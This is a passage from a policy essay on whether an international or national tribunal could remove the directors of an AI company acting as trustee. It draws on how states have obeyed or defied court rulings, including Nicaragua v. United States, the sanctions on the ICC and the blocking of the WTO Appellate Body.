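In March the judges order the company to preserve its customer records and not to move the model to another business. Without this order, the company could transfer the model to a new subsidiary outside the trust, and the hospital might win control of a company that owned nothing valuable. The judges leave the directors in office because patients depend on the company's other systems.

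The company then says it limited access because the model could help someone design a poison. A tribunal that could review only procedure would have to stop here, because the board had discussed the risk and voted. But an engineer gives the judges a list showing that dozens of American customers got the model without any security check. The tribunal's experts find that the Nairobi hospital had better security than those customers did. If the engineer had been forbidden to speak and the United States had been able to block an inspection, the hospital would probably have lost for lack of evidence.

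The tribunal's next step depends on why the company favoured its home state. If the directors did it to win government contracts, they committed misconduct. The tribunal can tell the custodian to dismiss them and elect people chosen by the successor named in the founding contract. If the contract had not named a successor, the judges would have to search for one while the old directors stayed in charge.

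But perhaps the US government had ordered the company not to export the model. The directors could then say that they had obeyed the law, and if misconduct were the only ground for removal, they would probably keep their jobs. If incapacity were also a ground, the tribunal could remove them because the company could no longer treat all countries equally. Yet the new directors would have to obey the same order, and so would anyone who tried to send the model to a successor abroad. Removing the directors would achieve nothing unless the United States had joined the system and promised not to obstruct the trust.

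### The states that could block it

A tribunal could therefore deal with a disloyal company without help from the company's home state, but not if that state required the disloyalty. This is the main objection to a tribunal, because the countries best able to block it are those whose companies it would judge. Finke puts the best American models about seven months ahead of China's, and neither government has an obvious reason to let foreign judges redistribute that technology. Chesterman wrote in 2025 that there was no political appetite for an AI body even close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

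Attitudes may have changed a little since then. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global body for AI safety, standards and oversight, led by the United States and with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). But a body led by the United States would be unlikely to start by giving a tribunal the power to dismiss the directors of American companies.

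Supporters of a tribunal could make access to chips conditional on joining it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes barring exports of advanced chips to countries without certified AI regulation. Governments could also stop a company that rejected oversight from accumulating large numbers of chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain can each be performed by only one to three companies in the world, whereas the nuclear goods under international export controls each have between six and 59 manufacturers.

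This would put pressure on a country that needed to import chips. It would put much less pressure on the United States, which designs most of the best chips and whose export controls Belfield wants to build on. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory withhold their machines and factories from American companies, but both depend on the United States for their security. China would have one more reason to make its own chips.

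Restricting access to customers might work better against an American company. The European Union could require any company that sold its most advanced AI there to accept the tribunal. A company that earned much of its revenue in Europe might agree, unless the US government forbade it or threatened tariffs in return. Large investors could make the same demand before investing, although the tribunal might one day reduce their profits.

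A company can agree to arbitration in its founding contract even if its home state is reluctant to take part. More than 170 countries, including the United States and China, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which generally requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. But the American and Chinese commitments cover only commercial disputes, and a court can refuse to enforce an award that violates its country's public policy. A judge might reject on either ground an award that changed who controlled a strategic technology. The custodian's special share would make the award easier to carry out, but Congress could still cancel the share's voting rights by law.

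Timing may do more than pressure to get companies to accept a tribunal. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that promises to share AI's gains are more likely to be accepted, and to last, if made before the gains arrive. They cite the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise to give away any profits above a very high level, such as 1% of the world's economic output. A company that may never earn that much loses little by promising. A company that is unsure whether it will lead might also accept a removal tribunal, because the tribunal would protect it if a competitor won.

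The argument is reasonable for companies, whose ranking can still change. It is weaker for states, because the United States and China already know they are ahead of nearly everyone else. The law of the sea is a discouraging precedent, since the United States rejected the seabed rules long before anyone could mine there commercially. The most realistic start is therefore probably a contract with one or two companies that want to prove they are trustworthy, in a country whose government does not actively object. Such a tribunal would have no power over the trustees that most needed one, but it would produce rules and experience that a later treaty could use.

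### The danger of the tribunal itself

A court that could remove whoever controlled the most capable AI would have a dangerous power of its own. Someone who wanted the technology might find it easier to corrupt a few judges than to build a rival system. A mistaken removal would also be hard to undo, because a successor that had received the models could keep a copy even if an appeal restored the old trustee.

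Requiring a large majority reduces this danger but makes it easier for a disloyal trustee to stay. If removal takes seven votes out of nine, a person who wants to overthrow a loyal trustee has to corrupt at least seven judges, but a disloyal trustee needs only three to stay. With a simple majority, each would need five. Requiring seven votes would make sense if wrongly removing a loyal trustee were much worse than delaying the removal of a disloyal one, as it might be if the successor would gain sole control of the most powerful AI in existence. If several trustees held comparable systems, removing one would transfer less power, and a simple majority would be easier to defend.

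Separating removal from the choice of a successor would help more. The founding contract would list the candidates in order, and the tribunal would never hold the models or decide who got them. If none of the candidates could serve, the custodian would keep the models locked away until the parties to the contract agreed on somebody. Judges who could not reward a friend would have less reason to dismiss an honest trustee, and outsiders would have less reason to bribe them. But people who wanted the technology would then try to get onto the list, so the struggle for control would partly move to the drafting of the contract.

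Fixed terms would reduce the need for a tribunal. If a trustee's powers ended after five years unless an independent body renewed them, a bad trustee would lose office without anyone having to prove misconduct. The tribunal would then be needed mainly for trustees that were too dangerous to leave in place until their terms ended, and for those that refused to leave. But an honest trustee might spend its last year trying to please the renewal body, and five years could be far too long to wait if AI continues to improve quickly.

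## Would a removal order be obeyed, and would it come in time?

A company would probably have to obey a court in its home state, unless that state's government wanted the directors to stay. A powerful state could ignore an international court, as the United States did in 1986. An order from either court might also come too late. The ICJ took five years and eight months to reject Ethiopia and Liberia's claim against South Africa, by which time a trustee with a five-year term would have left office.

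### Who carries out a judgment

The ICJ has no police or bailiffs. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member promises to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If the losing state does not comply, the winner can go to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures "if it deems necessary". *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) reports that the Council has never used this power, probably in part because any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The Charter makes a state abstain from some Council votes on its own disputes, but that rule does not cover Article 94, so a permanent member can veto enforcement of a judgment against itself. Julia Sebutinde, a judge at the ICJ, describes compliance as voluntary and enforcement as a political process.

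Under Article 39 of Annex VI to the Convention on the Law of the Sea, decisions of the Seabed Disputes Chamber are enforceable in every member state in the same way as judgments of that state's highest court, with no vote needed. If the Chamber ordered a mining company to pay damages, the International Seabed Authority could seek enforcement in any member state where the company had money. It could not use Article 39 in the United States, which has not joined the Convention. A treaty on AI trustees should copy this rule, though the rule would not apply in the trustee's home state if that state didn't join.

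National courts have the strongest powers. A judge can hold a disobedient person in contempt and fine them for each day of delay or jail them until they comply. US federal judges can also appoint someone else to do what a party refuses to do, such as sign a transfer, and the signature then counts as the party's own. Delaware's Court of Chancery can declare who a company's valid directors are, which gives banks and employees good reason to stop taking instructions from anyone else.

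Large companies sometimes disobey court orders. In 2021 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in *Musk v. Altman*, ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. In April 2025, more than a year after the order took effect, she found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed it, held the company in contempt and referred the matter to federal prosecutors.

These powers are weaker if the government sides with the trustee. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the US Justice Department, and a president can pardon people convicted of criminal contempt, as Donald Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017. Trump also declined for about a year to enforce the law on TikTok's sale, even though the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld it.

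### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. In early 1984 the CIA had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice on 9 April, relying on both countries' optional-clause declarations, in which they had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance (ICJ 1986).

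Three days before the filing, the US government had told the UN that its declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. But the United States had promised in the declaration to give six months' notice before ending it, and the Court held it to that promise. The United States also argued that Nicaragua had never completed its own acceptance, which dated from 1929. The judges ruled that Nicaragua's acceptance was valid anyway, partly because official publications had listed Nicaragua as bound for decades and nobody had objected. In November 1984 they upheld jurisdiction under the declarations by 11 votes to 5, and under a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries by 14 votes to 2.

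The United States withdrew from the case in January 1985 and gave notice in October that it was ending its declaration, but neither step stopped the proceedings.

On 27 June 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs. The American declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excluded some disputes about multilateral treaties, and the judges voted 11 to 4 to apply that exclusion, according to the ICJ's summary of the judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. They therefore decided the case under customary law and the friendship treaty, not the UN Charter. They ruled that the United States had to stop and pay reparation, in an amount to be settled later.

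Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council. In July and October 1986, 11 of the 15 members voted for resolutions calling for compliance, and the United States vetoed both. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, but it could not order the United States to comply. That year Congress approved $100 million for the Contras. Some American citizens living in Nicaragua asked the US courts to stop the funding on the basis of the judgment, and an appeals court refused in 1988.

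After the Sandinistas lost the 1990 election, the National Assembly passed a law to preserve the claim to compensation, as Envío's *Central America* describes. But the new government wanted good relations with Washington and dropped the case in 1991, and the United States never paid.

The mining of Nicaragua's harbors stopped in 1984, but the International Court of Justice's interim order against it contributed little to that. The US Senate had condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12 a month before the order.

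### How often states obey

Open defiance like this is rare. Garay and colleagues quote a 2004 study by Constanze Schulte that found only four cases in which a state (Albania, Iceland, Iran and the United States) openly and wilfully disregarded an ICJ judgment. Schulte thought later compliance or political change had reduced the damage even in these cases.

Paulson's *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (2004), which covers only final judgments, reports that states fully complied with 80% of decisions from 1946 to 1987 and 60% from 1987 to 2004. In 2014 Joan Donoghue, then an ICJ judge, put compliance at perhaps three-quarters, depending on how one classifies some cases.

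Webb, in *Patience and Perseverance*, looked at 20 final judgments from about the last decade and found compliance more mixed. Five imposed no obligation. Of the others that she classified, states complied fully with five, partly with four and not at all with four. Her count may be a little harsh, because she put a 2023 judgment that left Iran and the United States to negotiate compensation among the four failures after only about seven months, when nobody had reported any talks.

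States comply most reliably with rulings on borders. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* counts 29 rulings by the ICJ and its predecessor. States carried out 25 of them, carried out three more after an appeal, and failed to carry out one. Webb also found that states had apparently complied with all but one of 15 final rulings by law-of-the-sea tribunals. The exception was the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea, which China rejected.

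Some of the border cases resemble removing a trustee, because a state had to give up territory it controlled. In February 1994 the Court awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a desert region that Libya occupied. Libya first rejected the judgment and reportedly sent more troops, but it had withdrawn them by the end of May. Nigeria resisted a 2002 judgment that gave the Bakassi Peninsula to Cameroon, then agreed in 2006 to leave after the UN helped negotiate the handover. So states sometimes give up valuable things because a court orders it. But nobody could easily check whether a government had kept a copy of an AI model, in the way that Chad could check whether Libyan soldiers had left.

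These rates probably overstate the chance that a state would obey an order to give up advanced AI. Neighbours in a border dispute often both want a final answer. Heather Jones, in *Why Comply?* (2012), lists this need for an answer as one of four influences on compliance, along with pressure from abroad, politics at home and the content of the judgment. She expects defiance when a judgment conflicts with a state's self-interest or threatens its regime, and a government might think that losing its most powerful technology would do both.

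A willing government may also be unable to comply. In the Mexican death-row case, President George W. Bush told state courts to carry out the review the ICJ had ordered. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that neither the ICJ's judgment nor the president's instruction bound Texas. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August. A president who wanted to obey an order to replace an AI company's directors might likewise need Congress to pass a new law.

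States comply less often with provisional measures, the Court's interim orders. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* puts the compliance rate at about 50% since 2001, and falling. Garay and colleagues say that Myanmar, Russia and Israel have largely ignored the orders against them in three prominent cases. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine immediately, and the Kremlin's spokesman refused at once.

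Since February 2026, the Court has published the reports it asks states to file on how they are carrying out interim orders, according to *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026). Publication makes it easier for other governments to see which states are disobeying, though Russia's refusal was already public.

### What governments do to courts

A government that loses a case can also attack the court. In *Campbell v. Zimbabwe*, white farmers challenged Zimbabwe's seizure of their land without compensation. In November 2008 the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, a regional group of states, ruled that the seizures were racially discriminatory and that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to its courts. Zimbabwe refused to comply, and the tribunal reported it to the group's leaders. In 2010 they suspended the tribunal instead of disciplining Zimbabwe.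 Two years later they decided that any new tribunal would hear only disputes between states, so people like the farmers could no longer sue.

South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the country's president had acted unlawfully by taking part in that decision, but the tribunal was not reinstated.

The United States disabled the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) by blocking appointments to it, which any one country can do because the WTO fills vacancies by consensus. The body had seven members and needed three for each appeal, but by December 2019 only one was left. A country that loses a trade case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. The United States said the members had exceeded their powers and missed deadlines. Some other governments shared parts of that complaint, but a court without judges cannot correct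 its mistakes. A tribunal for AI trustees should let its judges stay until they are replaced, and should not let any one state veto the replacements.

The harshest measures target the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States, which is not a member, objects to the court's claim to jurisdiction over Americans and Israelis and to its arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By August 2026 the US government had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges, including its president, Tomoko Akane, according to AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026). One of them, the Canadian Kimberly Prost, lost her credit cards and access to Amazon's voice assistant.

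On 9 October the US government extended the sanctions to the whole court. Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." The main restrictions will punish companies and individuals that provide services to the court. They are due to take effect on 7 April 2027, according to bdnews24's *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the delay an ultimatum to the court's member states.

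Three of the judges had sued in New York. JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* reports that on 23 November Judge Jesse Furman held that the president had the legal authority to issue the sanctions order, but let part of their case continue. He called the sanctions a sharp departure from American tradition but said his court "is not free to second-guess" them. In a separate ruling he barred the government from punishing people for speech such as giving evidence to the ICC.

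The 125 member states met in The Hague a week later. Diplomats were discussing limits on the court's jurisdiction, including over sitting heads of state, but had no concrete proposal to amend its founding treaty. Seven countries had announced over the previous year that they would leave, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. The court had replaced Microsoft's software and paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries in advance, and diplomats were considering whether the European Central Bank could handle the court's money.

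The ICC has kept working, and the trial of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte opened on 30 November. But a tribunal that tried to remove an American AI trustee could face the same treatment. The tribunal would need banks and computers outside the trustee's home state from its first day, and it should not rely on the trustee's AI.

### Slow courts and fast technology

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete with 50% reliability, based on how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The table compares that rate with five cases.

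| Case | What the claimant had waited for | Time since filing | Doublings at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seabed contractors | Interim orders, partly granted | 43 days | 0.5 |
| Sudan v. United Arab Emirates | Interim order, refused, and the end of the case | 61 days | 0.7 |
| *Musk v. Altman* | Dismissal after trial | Just over 21 months | 7 |
| Nicaragua v. United States | Final judgment | Almost 27 months | 9 |
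| South West Africa | Rejection of the claim | 5 years 8 months | 23 |

Seven doublings would mean tasks more than a hundred times as long. Later estimates in 2026 put the doubling time nearer four months, which would still give about five doublings during Musk's case. The comparison fails over a period long enough to give the figure of 23, because nobody can sensibly extend the trend that far. METR's tasks also come mostly from software, and the ability to complete longer tasks does not directly give more power to whoever controls the system.

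Even a much slower rate would cause trouble for a court. By the time the judges decided whether the Nairobi hospital should have had the company's medicine-designing model, the company might have replaced that model several times. The hospital would win access to an obsolete model unless the order also covered later ones. Similarly, an order to transfer the trust to a successor would miss newer systems if it listed particular ones. Meanwhile, the directors could use each new model to earn money, win over governments and prepare their defence.

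A faster final judgment would help only up to a point, because judges need time to hear experts and examine a company's records. A trustee removed after a six-week trial could fairly complain that it had not had a proper hearing.

### Acting before the judgment

Interim orders therefore matter more than final judgments. The two fastest results in the table came from requests for interim orders. Nicaragua got its interim order in 31 days, more than two years before it won its case. An early order can keep the models, records and money where they are, so that the final judgment can still transfer them.

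National judges can act even faster. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. In an emergency, the judge can do this without hearing the other side, but the order then normally expires within 14 days. An injunction that lasts longer takes more time to get. Musk waited about three months before a judge denied his request to stop OpenAI's conversion.

Even a fast order from the ICJ may not be obeyed. In March 1999 Germany asked the Court to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, the next day. Within about 24 hours, the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him that same day. Two years later the Court ruled that such orders are binding, which the United States had disputed.

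So states have the worst record of obeying the kinds of orders that an AI claimant would need most. A tribunal could partly solve this by directing the orders at somebody other than the trustee. It could order the custodian who holds the special share to block any sale of the models, or order an independent data centre to keep copies of the records. Both would have less to gain from disobeying than the trustee's directors would. Suppliers in the trustee's home state might still face pressure from its government, as the companies that serve the ICC do.

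Interim orders are also more likely to be wrong, because judges issue them before hearing all the evidence. An order to preserve records does very little harm to an innocent trustee, so a court can issue one on fairly weak evidence. Putting a temporary manager in charge should require much stronger evidence and an early date for review.

### When nobody enforces the ruling

A ruling that the loser ignores can still change what others do. Garay and colleagues argue that complying with an ICJ decision is an obligation owed to all states, so any state could take countermeasures against one that disobeys, such as suspending a treaty benefit. They reason that because countries have given up war as a way to settle disputes, they all have an interest in a working court.

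However, the Court's Statute makes a decision binding only on the parties to the case. Garay and colleagues answer that a duty can bind only the losing state and still be owed to everybody. This view is logically possible, but no court has adopted it, and it would help powerful states most. A trustee might have to negotiate if the Netherlands stopped exporting chip-making machines to the trustee's home state, but losing Iceland's exports would hardly affect it.

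The South African case offers mixed evidence that such pressure works. In a 1971 opinion, the ICJ told states not to recognise South Africa's rule in Namibia, and almost none did. The Security Council imposed an arms embargo in 1977, and in 1985 foreign banks refused to renew their loans to South Africa. But the Council and the banks were responding mainly to apartheid and violence inside South Africa, and South Africa withdrew from Namibia as part of a deal to end a war in Angola. The ICJ's opinion gave the pressure a legal basis, but nobody can say how much sooner it made South Africa leave.

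The smaller effects of international rulings are easier to trace. After Zimbabwe refused to obey the regional tribunal, farmers used South African courts to enforce an order for legal costs, and a house that Zimbabwe's government owned in Cape Town went to auction in 2015. Russia boycotted an arbitration over its seizure of the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise*, and the arbitrators awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million in 2017. Russia agreed to a settlement in 2019. Both governments lost money, but collecting money is far easier than taking control of an AI system.

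A company depends more than a state does on people who can leave. Banks might refuse to lend to the company if its directors' authority was in doubt, because a later court could cancel the loan. Insurers and auditors would have similar worries. If the American government backed the removal, it could speed this up with sanctions. Businesses quickly stopped serving the ICC judges it sanctioned. Investors might sell their shares, although those who profited from the breach would have reason to support the old directors.

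Employees could matter most, since a successor with the models but no engineers would struggle to run them. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the return of a chief executive whom the board had lawfully dismissed. A court's finding that directors had enriched themselves might have turned the same employees against him, or they might have followed him to Microsoft anyway. Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so they would have a reason to resist a removal order that threatened the share price. A founding contract could reduce that risk by promising to let staff keep their jobs and shares under the successor.
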